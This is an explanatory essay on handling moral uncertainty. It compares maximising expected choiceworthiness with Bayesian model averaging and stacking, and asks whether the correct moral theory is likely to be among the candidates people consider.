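# Combining moral theories when none of them is correct: lessons from model stacking

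## Acting on several moral theories and averaging several statistical models

Moral uncertainty is doubt about what one morally ought to do that would remain even if one knew every other relevant fact. A shopper might know how a pig lived and died, and how much the family will enjoy the pork, and still not know whether eating it is wrong. Morally uncertain people usually consider more than one moral theory without being sure of any, and they have to act before anyone settles the question.

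Statisticians face a similar problem when several models of the same data look plausible and they need a forecast. In both fields the best-known answer is a weighted average. Philosophers who use maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) average the theories' assessments of each option, giving more weight to the theories they find more probable. Statisticians who use Bayesian model averaging (BMA) average the models' predictions, with weights that come from Bayes' rule. BMA is known to be unreliable in some cases where every model on the list is false. That is a reason to examine MEC closely too, since the correct moral theory may well be one that nobody has written down.

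### Expected choiceworthiness

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Harry, who is choosing between meat and a vegetarian dish for dinner. He thinks it pretty unlikely that animals matter morally. Ordering meat is a grave wrong if they do matter, but if they don't, ordering the vegetarian dish means a less enjoyable meal for no good reason.

In this literature, a moral theory is a view about how strong the reasons for each option are, or at least about how the options rank. One example is utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. MacAskill and colleagues also treat single moral considerations, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die, in the same way as full theories. So "animals matter" and "animals do not matter" can serve as Harry's two theories.

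Choiceworthiness is the overall strength of the reasons for an option according to a given theory, and it is defined only relative to a theory. It includes all of a person's reasons, even self-interested ones, which is why the nicer meal counts for something in Harry's case.

Credence is degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and here it mostly means the degree of belief that a given moral theory is correct. MacAskill and colleagues argue that it makes sense to give a moral theory a credence of 20% even if moral theories, when true, are necessarily true. They compare this to the thousandth digit of π, which either is a 7 or isn't, regardless of chance. Someone who has never worked out the digit should still be willing to pay 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7, because their credence of 0.1 measures their own ignorance. MacAskill and colleagues also think most people should spread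 their moral credences more widely than they do. In the psychological research they cite, people who say they are 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time, and MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to expect people to do better in ethics.

The expected choiceworthiness of an option $A$ is then

$$EC(A)=\sum_i C(T_i)\,CW_i(A)$$

where $C(T_i)$ is one's credence in theory $T_i$, and $CW_i(A)$ is the choiceworthiness of $A$ according to that theory. In words: take the option's score on each theory, multiply it by the credence in the theory, and add up the results. MEC is the rule that one should choose the option with the highest total. The "should" is of a particular kind. MacAskill and colleagues call the option that comes out on top *appropriate*, meaning that a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs would prefer it. Harry can do the appropriate thing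 and still, if the theory he thought unlikely is the correct one, do the wrong thing.

The book leaves Harry's dinner without numbers, so the ones below are invented.

| | Animals matter (credence 0.2) | Animals do not matter (credence 0.8) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | −40 | 0 | −8 |
| Vegetarian | 0 | −5 | −4 |

The meat scores 0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × 0 = −8 and the vegetarian dish scores 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (−5) = −4, so under MEC Harry should order the vegetarian dish, even though he thinks it four times as likely that animals don't matter. If $c$ is his credence that animals matter, the expected loss is $40c$ from the meat and $5(1-c)$ from the vegetarian dish. These are equal at $c = 1/9$ (about 0.11), so he should order the meat only if $c$ is lower than that.

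The obvious rival is My Favourite Theory. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) defines it as the rule that a choice is conscientious if and only if some theory permits it and one has no more credence in any other theory. Under this rule, Harry would order the meat however grave a wrong that might be on the theory he finds less likely, because the rule ignores how much is at stake.

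The main argument for averaging instead is an analogy with ordinary risk. A driver who thinks there is probably nobody behind a blind corner should still slow down, because hitting someone would be so much worse than arriving late. MacAskill and colleagues hold that moral doubt should be treated the same way. In their example, Sophie is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but uncertain whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual (what can chickens experience?) or moral (which experiences make something a person?). If the two kinds of doubt called for different decision rules, she might have to put serious effort into finding out which kind she has before deciding what to eat, which seems bizarre.

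MacAskill and Ord (2018) point out in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* that expected choiceworthiness is undefined unless the theories supply amounts, not just rankings, and those amounts can be compared across theories. If we divide the "animals matter" column in Harry's table by four, the wrong of eating meat becomes −10 and the meat's total rises to −2, which beats the other dish's −4. Each theory still ranks the two dishes as before, but the intertheoretic comparison, meaning how much is at stake on one theory relative to the other, has changed. Gustafsson calls the need for such comparisons the main drawback of an otherwise compelling principle, because moral theories typically don't specify how to compare their amounts with those of other theories.

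(The real dinner is messier than the table in another way as well. Some people have credence in the view that it is good to bring a creature with a decent life into existence, and MacAskill and colleagues note that this could supply a moral reason on the side of eating meat from well-kept animals. Two theories and two dishes are a toy.)

### Bayes' rule and model averaging

A statistical model is a hypothesis about the process that produced some data, precise enough to give each possible observation a probability. "This coin lands heads half the time" is a simple example. Most models also contain parameters, which are quantities, such as the coin's bias, that the model doesn't specify and the statistician has to estimate.

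Hinne, Gronau and colleagues (2020), in *A Conceptual Introduction to Bayesian Model Averaging*, explain the method with the example of a late train. A waiting passenger considers three explanations: a serious accident, a hailstorm, or a slow freight train on the line ahead. Each explanation is a model because it implies its own range of likely delays. The passenger gives them probabilities of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.60. These are *prior* probabilities, the passenger's degrees of belief before seeing the evidence, and they are credences in the same sense as Harry's.

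Now suppose that twenty minutes pass with no train. To learn from this, the passenger needs to know how probable such a wait was under each explanation. Let the probability be 1 given an accident, 0.6 given hail, and 0.1 given a freight train. These figures, and the delays further down, are also invented. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching probability of the evidence, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1.

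| | Prior | Probability of the wait | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.150 | 0.417 |
| Hailstorm | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.150 | 0.417 |
| Freight train | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.167 |

The last column holds the *posterior* probabilities, the degrees of belief after the evidence. The freight train has gone from clear favourite to outsider. For models $M_1,\dots,M_K$ and data $y$, the rule is

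$$p(M_k\mid y)=\frac{p(y\mid M_k)\,p(M_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}p(y\mid M_j)\,p(M_j)}$$

with the prior written $p(M_k)$ and the posterior $p(M_k\mid y)$.

The remaining term, $p(y\mid M_k)$, is the *marginal likelihood*, and it deserves some care because everything the data contribute to the weights goes through it. A *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data given one particular value of a model's parameters. But a model with open parameters gives no single such probability. The hailstorm might be light, in which case a wait of over twenty minutes has a probability of, say, 0.3, or heavy, in which case it has a probability of 0.9. If the passenger thinks light and heavy storms equally likely, the hailstorm model as a whole gives the wait a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6, and that is where the table's figure came from. The marginal likelihood is this average: the probability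 of the data under the model, taken over all the parameter values that the model allows, with each value counting in proportion to how plausible it seemed beforehand. When the parameter $\theta_k$ varies continuously, the sum becomes an integral:

$$p(y\mid M_k)=\int p(y\mid\theta_k,M_k)\,p(\theta_k\mid M_k)\,d\theta_k$$

A model whose prior covers a huge range of parameter values gets a low marginal likelihood, even if some value in that range fits the data very well, because the average includes all the values that fit badly. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the data place a parameter somewhere between −1 and 1. A bell-shaped prior centred on 0 with a scale of 10 is already nearly flat over that range, so increasing the scale to 100 or 1,000 would hardly change the estimate of the parameter, but it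 divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100.

With posterior probabilities in hand, the averaging is easy. If $\Delta$ is the quantity of interest, such as the length of the delay, then BMA gives

$$p(\Delta\mid y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(\Delta\mid M_k,y)\,p(M_k\mid y)$$

which is each model's prediction multiplied by that model's posterior probability, and then the sum over all the models. The evidence enters twice, since it changes both the weights and what each model predicts. Before the wait, the passenger might have expected a delay of 180 minutes from an accident, 30 from hail and 5 from a freight train, for an average of 37.5. After twenty minutes without a train, short delays are out of the question. The expected delay is still 180 minutes given an accident, but it is now 42 given hail and 24 given a freight train, and the new weights bring the average to 96.5 minutes.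 It is probably time to look for a taxi.

A delay of 96.5 minutes is not especially likely on any of the three explanations. Hinne and colleagues attribute this oddity to reducing a whole distribution to one number, though they add that the average is still the best single guess if the penalty for an error grows with its square. BMA produces the whole distribution, which here has one peak at under an hour and another at around three hours. Picking the most probable model and ignoring the rest would also have been worse at the start, because a passenger who assumed a freight train was the cause had a 0.40 probability of being wrong.

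### Whether the truth is on the list

The passenger's three priors add up to 1, so a signal failure gets a probability of 0. If a signal failure did stop the train, the passenger will never come to believe it, however long the wait, because Bayes' rule only moves probability among the explanations already under consideration. Statisticians therefore distinguish cases by how the truth relates to the *candidate set*, the list of models they are combining. The usual labels come from the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, and the $\mathcal{M}$ in them stands for the list.

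In an **M-closed** problem, the true model is on the list, and the only uncertainty is which one it is. For example, someone draws a die from a box that holds only fair dice and dice loaded to land on six three times as often as fair ones, and rolls it repeatedly. Either the fair-die model or the loaded-die model is exactly right.

In an **M-complete** problem, the true model is not on the list, but people can conceive of it. An engineer may be convinced that a full simulation of the air around a wing would give the right answer, but still compare three rough formulas because the simulation would take months to run. Yao and colleagues mention that people may work with models they know to be false because those models are easier to compute or explain.

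In an **M-open** problem, the true model is not among the candidates and nobody can write it down. For example, someone predicting which jokes will make a friend laugh can do better than guessing by using rules of thumb about puns and the friend's mood, but no one could set out the process that produces the laughter. For Yao and colleagues, a true model still exists, and people may be unable to write it down because it is too difficult or because they lack the time or expertise. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, call a problem M-open only if no true model can even be imagined, so that it would be a mistake to assume there is one. They prefer this stricter definition because it keeps M-complete and M-open problems from overlapping. The difference will matter for ethics, where some philosophers think there is a correct theory to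 be found and others doubt it.

In both M-complete and M-open problems, every model on the list is false, a condition statisticians call *misspecification*. Yao and colleagues regard BMA as appropriate for M-closed problems, but in the other two, as data accumulate, it ends up putting all its weight on the single model closest to the truth, even where a mixture would predict better. They propose stacking, which chooses the weights by how well the mixture predicts observations kept out of the fitting. Physicists who combine rival models of the same system have found the same limit. Nuclear TALENT's teaching chapter *Model averaging and mixing* describes BMA as successful only in the M-closed case.

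Harry's credences of 0.2 and 0.8 also add up to 1, so they leave no room for a third theory that gives animals some moral standing on grounds found in neither of his two. Anyone who divides all their credence among the theories in a textbook likewise leaves no room for a theory outside it. If MEC works the way BMA does, does it fail where BMA fails?

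## Where expected choiceworthiness matches Bayesian model averaging and where it does not

Both rules compute a weighted sum:

$$EC(A)=\sum_i C(T_i)\,CW_i(A)\qquad\qquad p(\Delta\mid y)=\sum_k p(M_k\mid y)\,p(\Delta\mid M_k,y)$$

Most of the terms pair off.

| Role in the sum | MEC | BMA |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Moral theory $T_i$ | Model $M_k$ |
| Weight | Credence $C(T_i)$ | Posterior probability $p(M_k\mid y)$ |
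| What the candidate supplies | Choiceworthiness $CW_i(A)$ | Prediction $p(\Delta\mid M_k,y)$ |
| Result | Expected choiceworthiness $EC(A)$ | Averaged prediction $p(\Delta\mid y)$ |
| Evidence behind the weights | No term in the formula | Data $y$ |
| Final step | Choose the option with the highest total | None |

The third row fits least well, because a prediction is a probability for something that will or won't happen, while choiceworthiness is a score for an option. MEC is closer to how the passenger with the late train then decides between waiting and taking a taxi. The passenger works out how bad each option would be under every explanation of the delay, and averages the results using the posterior probabilities. MEC uses the same sum, but the passenger averages over three accounts of what happened on the line with one set of values, while Harry averages over two sets of values with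 one account of what happened to the pig.

### The argument from analogy

Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, set out the analogy with ordinary risk as an argument with two premises. The first is that people should handle moral uncertainty the way they handle empirical uncertainty, meaning doubt about ordinary facts. The second is that the right way to handle empirical uncertainty is to maximise expected value. The conclusion is that the right way to handle moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness.

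MacAskill and colleagues support the first premise with the case of Sophie and the chicken and with an argument about arbitrariness. We can divide the things a person might be unsure of in many ways, such as into necessary and contingent truths, or into claims about biology and claims about everything else. Nobody thinks those divisions call for different decision rules, so it would be odd if the division between moral and non-moral claims did.

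The second premise doesn't depend on one particular theory of risk. MacAskill and colleagues are open to a rival theory, on which a person's attitude to risk affects how much each outcome counts. If that theory is right for empirical uncertainty, they would use it for moral uncertainty too. So the analogy supports using whatever works best for empirical uncertainty, which doesn't clearly favour weighting by credence. If forecasters who know that all their models are false do better with weights fitted to held-out data, the same argument supports trying such weights in ethics, provided that something in ethics can serve as the data.

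In a 2023 post for the London School of Economics, the philosopher Luca Zanetti disputes both reasons given for the first premise. On Sophie's case, Zanetti replies that a person torn between conflicting moral theories must know what those theories prescribe, and so should be able to tell how much of the doubt is moral. This reply seems hasty, because Sophie may have only a hunch that a chicken might be a person, with no worked-out theories behind it.

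The reply about arbitrariness is better. Risk analysts already treat the randomness of a process, such as the next roll of a die, differently from their own ignorance about the process. They also worry about *model risk*, the risk of relying on a mathematical model whose equations or parameter values may be wrong. Zanetti notes that there is no agreed response to model uncertainty, and that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has gradually moved from precise probabilities to verbal levels of confidence, ranging from "very low" to "very high". If some moral doubt is like model uncertainty, then treating it "like empirical uncertainty" doesn't necessarily mean taking an average.

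Zanetti makes a fairly narrow claim about models for comparing moral theories, such as treating the theories as voters or putting them all on one scale. The proposal is to choose options that do well enough on several of these models, which doesn't require a moral theory to be a model itself. But the point extends further. "Empirical uncertainty" covers both uncertainty about the roll of a die that everyone knows is fair and uncertainty over a list of explanations for a late train that are all wrong. The argument from analogy doesn't settle which of these cases a list of moral theories resembles.

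### Harsanyi's theorem with theories in place of people

The draft paper *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* (Hänni and Popper, 2023) arrives at a weighted sum without relying on the analogy. It adapts a theorem about groups of people that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, replacing the people with moral theories.

The theorem has two conditions. One is coherence, for the decision-maker and for every theory. A coherent ranking covers gambles as well as sure outcomes, and obeys the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which together make it equivalent to maximising the expected value of some function. Call that function $u_i$ for theory $i$ and $U$ for the decision-maker. The other condition is respect for unanimity: if one gamble is at least as good as another on every theory, the decision-maker must rank it at least as high.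 It follows that

$$U=c_0+\sum_i c_i\,u_i,\qquad c_i\ge 0$$

so the decision-maker maximises a weighted sum of the theories' values, with no negative weights.

Every gamble has a list of expected scores, one for each theory. If two gambles have the same list, they tie on every theory, so respect for unanimity makes the decision-maker indifferent between them. A gamble's value to the decision-maker therefore depends only on its list. If a coin toss decides between two gambles, the list for the coin toss lies halfway between their lists, and coherence puts its value halfway between their values. A function that does this for every such mixture has to be a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant. Because doing better on all the theories can never count as doing worse, none of the weights needs to be negative.

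MEC passes the theorem's test, with credences as the weights, but so does My Favourite Theory, with a weight of 1 on the favourite and 0 on the rest. When two theories disagree about a single pair of options, suitable weights can justify either choice. The theorem can rule out a rule only across several choices, because the same weights have to account for all of them. Nash bargaining, a rule from the theory of negotiation, fails that test. Hänni and Popper add that any rule that passes can be redescribed as MEC by picking suitable credences or intertheoretic comparisons. For example, Harry would make the same choice with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 if the losses were 16 and 8 instead of 40 and 5.

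The discussion so far has assumed that nobody learns anything. When the parties disagree about what they will observe, fixed weights can leave every party expecting less than it could get under another policy. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

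Both prefer the second plan, but no robot with fixed weights will carry it out. With equal weights, for example, it would always split the cake, since 20 + 20 is more than 30. The weights have to change once the robot sees the cake's color. If they start at 0.5 each and the cake turns out to be red, multiplying each weight by the probability its owner gave to red leaves 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10.

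Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, give the general result. Call a plan *Pareto optimal* if no other plan is better for one party without being worse for another, where each party judges by their own beliefs. A plan is Pareto optimal exactly when there are starting weights $w_i$ such that, at every step, it picks the action that maximises

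$$\sum_i w_i\,P_i(\text{observations so far})\,E_i[u_i\mid\text{observations so far, action}]$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability that party $i$'s beliefs assigned to the observations, and $E_i$ is the expected value under those beliefs. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, but Critch and Russell call the process "algebraically similar to, but meaningfully different from" Bayesian updating. It works more like settling a bet, in which the party who predicted better gets more of what they want.

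Desai and colleagues observed this in a small simulation where a program moved across a grid with two possible goals. One party wanted the program to reach goal 1 and was certain that every move would succeed. The other wanted goal 2 and expected a fifth of the moves to fail. The program set off towards goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. When they put it on a grid where moves could fail, its first move failed. The weight on the party that had ruled out failures fell to zero and could not recover, because the weights are updated by multiplication.

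In Hänni and Popper's version, the theories agree about all ordinary facts and differ only over which moral intuitions people will have. Following a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, they treat intuition as a measuring instrument. A person who kills an animal will probably feel some guilt if animals matter, and is less likely to if they don't.

Suppose, for example, that Harry imagines a farmer killing a pig painlessly, and his intuition is that the farmer has done nothing wrong. Say that this intuition had a probability of 0.2 if animals matter and 0.7 if they don't. Multiplying the old weights by these probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for "animals matter" and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for "animals don't matter". After dividing by their total, "animals matter" has a weight of about 0.07. That is below the threshold of 1/9, so Harry now orders the meat.

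The method is only as good as the probabilities it uses. Hänni and Popper point out that people's intuitions contradict each other, so some must be mistaken, and a theory has to allow for mistakes or a single contrary intuition will eliminate it. The mistakes may also share a cause. If someone feels it is wrong to eat meat for dinner, and later feels it is wrong to eat meat as a late-night snack, the second feeling adds very little evidence, because one faulty disposition could produce both. If it counted as independent evidence, a person could push any theory's probability toward zero by asking the same question repeatedly.

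### What the theorem rescues

This derivation does not assume that one of the theories is correct. It requires only efficiency, with each theory's score calculated from that theory's own values and predictions. The robot's plan would be the better deal by both Alice's estimate and Bob's whether the real chance of a red cake was 50% or 3%. Someone who believes that every theory on the list is false can therefore keep using the weighted sum, and keep multiplying the weights by predictive success, without pretending that the problem is M-closed.

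It is much less clear that such a person can still call the weights credences. To prove their result, Desai and colleagues imagine a single combined problem in which a weighted coin decides whose beliefs and values are the real ones, so the weights are probabilities only of how that coin lands. The theorem also provides no basis for choosing the starting weights.

An option can also be efficient among the listed theories and disastrous by the standards of a theory missing from the list. And it is somewhat strange to want efficiency among theories at all. Alice and Bob have a claim to an efficient deal because they are people who stand to gain or lose, whereas a false moral theory loses nothing when someone ignores it. Perhaps the best answer is that a false theory can still be roughly right about something important, such as suffering or promises. But then the weights should reflect how nearly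 right each theory is, and about what, and we can't learn that from unanimity or coherence.

### Where the match breaks down

In BMA, the priors and the data determine the weights, whereas MEC needs credences but has no rule for updating them. Beyond warning against overconfidence, MacAskill and colleagues set aside the question of what credences to have. The formal framework in *Accounting for Context* (2026) likewise takes credences as an input, separate from the list of theories. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) define a theory's credence as the extent to which a given society advocates it. Expected choiceworthiness can be calculated just as well with these credences, although they measure popularity.

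Whether MEC inherits BMA's weakness depends on whether people update their moral credences. When every model is false, BMA goes wrong because of how accumulating data change the weights. This problem can't arise for someone who never updates their moral credences, though they will also never learn anything. Anyone who follows Hänni and Popper in combining MEC with Bayesian updating on intuitions should expect the problem, because their credences change in the same way as BMA's weights.

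Bayesian model averaging (BMA) produces a forecast, and we can judge how good it was once the train arrives. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) produces a choice instead, and nothing that happens after Harry eats his vegetables shows whether he chose well.

A choice also responds to the weights differently from a forecast. Harry orders the vegetarian dish whenever his credence that animals matter is above 1/9. Moving that credence from 0.2 to 0.9 does not change his order, but moving it from 0.12 to 0.10 does. A forecast would usually shift somewhat with each of those changes. An error in the moral weights therefore affects the choice only if it moves the credence across the threshold, which even a small error can do when the credence is close to it.

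Kaczmarek and Lloyd also object that MEC treats too few acts as optional. Suppose you could stop a runaway trolley from killing five strangers by putting your legs in its path. Common-sense morality permits this but doesn't require it. Even if you are confident that common sense is right, MEC recommends exactly one of the two options unless their totals tie. They blame the assumption that a single number can capture how strong the reasons for an option are. They would use two numbers, one for how strongly the reasons require the option and one for how strongly they justify it.

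**Units and outcomes.** The passenger's three explanations predict different delays, but all in minutes, and a clock will show how long the delay actually is. Switching to hours would scale every prediction by the same factor without changing the weights.

Moral theories have no common instrument for measuring choiceworthiness, and Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives two reasons to doubt that they share a unit. The first, which Makins calls the Reference Problem, is that choiceworthiness may mean different things in different theories, with no third theory available to convert between them. The second, the Scale Problem, can arise even when theories agree about the nature of choiceworthiness. Someone might be certain that scarce healthcare should favour the worse off, but unsure by how much. Each version of that view still allows a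 free choice of zero point and unit, and nothing in the versions determines how to align their scales.

Other theories provide no numbers to compare. Makins observes that the Ten Commandments give no score for coveting a neighbour's wife and don't rank options by how well they satisfy the commandments. Such a view can't be included in the MEC sum as it stands, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply to it either, because the theorem requires a complete ranking that extends to gambles.

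**Domination by high stakes.** Zanetti describes an agent with a credence of 0.495 in each of two theories, $T_1$ and $T_2$. Both give option C a value of 100 and option A a value of 0. The agent then hears of a third theory, $T_3$, and gives it a credence of 1%. On $T_3$, A is worth 9,999 and C, as Zanetti's arithmetic implies, is worth 0.

| | $T_1$ (0.495) | $T_2$ (0.495) | $T_3$ (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
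|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 9,999 | 99.99 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 | 99 |

MEC recommends A, although the agent is 99% confident in theories on which A is worthless. If the credence in $T_3$ fell to 0.9%, with the rest divided between the other two theories, MEC would recommend C instead, but raising the stakes on $T_3$ would make it recommend A again. Szabo and colleagues prove that MEC is fanatical in the strongest sense they define, and they suggest replacing it with rules that trim extreme scores or take the median.

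When BMA is used to forecast whether something will happen, no model can dominate in this way. Probabilities stay between 0 and 1, so a model with a weight of 0.01 can move the averaged probability of any event by at most one percentage point. Choiceworthiness has no such limit, so a theory with little credence can dominate the average. Makins calls this swamping, and notes that it comes from the same sensitivity to stakes that kept Harry from ordering the meat under MEC while he still had a credence of 0.2 that animals matter.

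The contrast with BMA is weaker when the quantity being averaged has no upper limit. If the passenger gave 1% to an explanation on which the train would be 9,999 minutes (about a week) late, that explanation alone would add about 100 minutes to the expected delay. MacAskill and colleagues make a similar point about infinite stakes with the example of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain that utilitarianism is correct, but has a very small credence in a view on which lying is infinitely wrong, so MEC seems to forbid the lie. But Doug should also have some credence in a view on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, and then MEC can't recommend anything. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the possibility of an infinitely good heaven causes the same problem for ordinary decisions, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it in ethics.

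That is a fair reply to the charge that moral uncertainty has a special problem with large numbers, but a practical difference remains. Every evening the trains run within an hour of schedule makes the week-long explanation less probable, whereas the credence in $T_3$ stays at 1% unless something can count as evidence against it.

### The same sum with different weights

There seems to be no published stacking rule for moral theories, but its simplest form is easy to write down:

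$$S(A)=\sum_i w_i\,CW_i(A),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1$$

This is the formula for expected choiceworthiness with $w_i$ in place of $C(T_i)$. Statistical stacking, as Yao and colleagues define it, likewise keeps BMA's weighted sum of predictions and changes only where the weights come from.

BMA and stacking can produce similar results with very different weights. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, had a language model write candidate statistical models to predict losses from natural hazards in US counties. For hurricanes, BMA put a weight of 1.000 on a single model. A version of stacking that penalises departures from the BMA weights gave 0.759 to a second model and 0.238 to a third. On counties kept out of the fitting, the two mixtures had nearly equal scores of −5.983 and −5.999.

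Harsanyi's theorem permits any weights that aren't negative, so it permits stacked weights as well as credences. If Harry's stacked weights happened to be 0.2 and 0.8, he would order the same dinner that MEC recommends at those credences. But his 0.2 would be the weight on "animals matter" that made the mixture fit best, and it can have that meaning even if both theories are false. A credence of 0.2 is the probability that "animals matter" is correct, which is hard to make sense of if you think the correct theory isn't on the list.

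## Whether the correct moral theory is on the list, and what credences mean if it is not

Harry's two theories are a toy example, and nobody would be surprised if both were false. It is harder to say whether the theories philosophers take seriously are all false too. An ethics course might cover utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, contractualism (on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject) and a few others. If one of these is exactly right, a careful student's credences can be probabilities in the ordinary sense, and the problem is M-closed.

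### Reasons to think that the list misses the truth

Moral theorists have traditionally looked for moral laws, universal principles without exceptions, so a counterexample to a rule about lying means the rule needs revising. In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers doubts that most ethicists looking for such laws would bet that anyone has found one yet.

This is one philosopher's impression of the profession, though a believable one. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show that the list of theories is incomplete. A detective with four equally likely suspects wouldn't bet on any one of them, but could still be certain that one of them was the murderer. In the same way, an ethicist with a credence of 0.25 in each of four theories won't bet on any of them, but is certain that one is correct. To show that the list is incomplete, we need a reason to think that all four are wrong.

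Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues from history that we are probably taking part in an enormous wrong without realising it. Nearly every past society did so, and many of the wrongdoers seem to have sincerely believed they were acting rightly. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. Ours is unlikely to be the first generation to get everything right, especially since the previous one took racial segregation for granted.

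Williams also argues that there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose you are 95% confident in each of 15 independent claims, such as that legal abortion is not a moral catastrophe and that the high American incarceration rate is not a moral catastrophe. Your confidence that all 15 are true should be 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%, which leaves a 54% chance of at least one mistake. That chance depends a lot on how the possible mistakes are related. It rises to 75% (15 × 5%) if no two of them could occur together, as when punishment can't be both too harsh and too lenient, and falls to 5% if the claims are either all true or all false. Williams thinks the true list is much longer and includes mistakes nobody has considered. One suggestion is that each human brain may contain a second conscious mind that takes orders from the first, in which case there are 300 million slaves in the United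 States whom no one has tried to help.

Both arguments are about a society's practices, and a society can have the right moral theory and still act terribly because it has its facts wrong. Whether the brain contains a second mind, for example, is mostly a factual question. But the historical argument also applies to lists of theories. A Roman who divided all their credence among the philosophical schools of the time would have given none to utilitarianism, which nobody set out in full until the eighteenth century. The list has grown since then and will probably keep growing.

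Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, considers the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. Most people find this absurd, but Beckstead argues that denying it conflicts with other principles that seem very obvious. Beckstead has no solution and recommends that we keep using the inconsistent principles, with some taste, because nobody knows a better consistent set. Inconsistent principles can't all be true, so anyone who takes this advice is knowingly using a false theory. Still, some theory on the list may give up exactly the right principle, and we may dislike it only because our intuitions are mistaken.

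Some philosophers think we shouldn't expect moral theories to be exactly true. According to *Modelling in Normative Ethics* (Roussos 2022), we can read much of moral philosophy as modelling, which means studying a simplified stand-in for something to learn about the thing itself. *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling* (Roussos 2021) gives the example of a fish pond. A short equation predicts next week's population from this week's, ignoring fishing and differences between fish. One of its numbers comes from observing that pond, so we wouldn't expect the equation to hold for another. Population ethicists similarly represent a whole human life by a single number for its welfare.

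Models of the same thing can also contradict each other without either failing. Someone studying waves may treat water as a continuous fluid, while someone studying how ink spreads treats it as moving particles. Roussos holds that a model succeeds if it is adequate for its purpose. In *A plea for modelling in ethics*, Bykvist and Roussos (2025) describe models as more local and less ambitious than theories, and want moral philosophers to use them more widely. Krister Bykvist also co-wrote *Moral Uncertainty*, which defends MEC. Defending MEC is compatible with calling for more modelling, but it is hard to see how a view offered as a local simplification could have a 30% chance of being the correct moral theory.

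This doesn't show that every theory on the list is a model. Bykvist and Roussos don't ask anyone to give up other methods, and plenty of utilitarians mean their principle literally. The same principle can even be a law for one person and a model for another. In Powers's example, one utilitarian believes that the right act is the one that will actually produce the most welfare. Since nobody can see the future, this person chooses the act with the highest expected welfare. The first utilitarian regards this rule as a useful but false model, while a second regards it as the moral law itself.

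Particularists go further and deny that there are any moral laws to find. On this view, associated with Jonathan Dancy, a fact that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count for nothing in another. If your neighbour lent you a book, that is normally a reason to give it back. If you then learn that the neighbour stole it from the library, the reason seems to disappear. Listing the exceptions in advance doesn't help much, because the exceptions have exceptions. If particularists are right, no set of principles is complete, and ethics would be M-open even by Le and Clarke's stricter definition.

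Powers says that most ethicists are not particularists, and most of these arguments leave room for a true theory that nobody has written down. So the problem may be M-open only in the looser sense that Yao and colleagues use. Either way, it would be rash to assume that a short list of textbook theories contains the correct one. I am less confident that it would be rash to assume this of a much longer list.

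### Making the list complete by definition

Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, defines a moral theory as "a maximally consistent conjunction of propositions about moral facts". A theory in this sense answers every moral question without contradicting itself. If every moral question has a true answer, then exactly one of these theories gets all the answers right, so a list of all of them must include the correct one. Even particularism fits this definition, because a theory can be an endless list of verdicts on particular cases, with no principles behind them.

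The definition makes the problem M-closed, but it also makes the list too long for anyone to use. Even 300 independent yes-or-no questions in ethics would produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ theories, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Lloyd acknowledges that the paper assumes, for simplicity, idealised reasoners who have credences over such theories.

Lloyd's own example shows how idealised they are. A banker plans to give most of her earnings to charity. She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which global health charities are by far the best choice, and 0.4 in a theory on which it is far better to help future generations. The two theories agree about everything else, including where she should work, what she should eat and what kind of friend she should be. Since each theory settles every moral question, she must be certain about all of ethics except her choice of charity.

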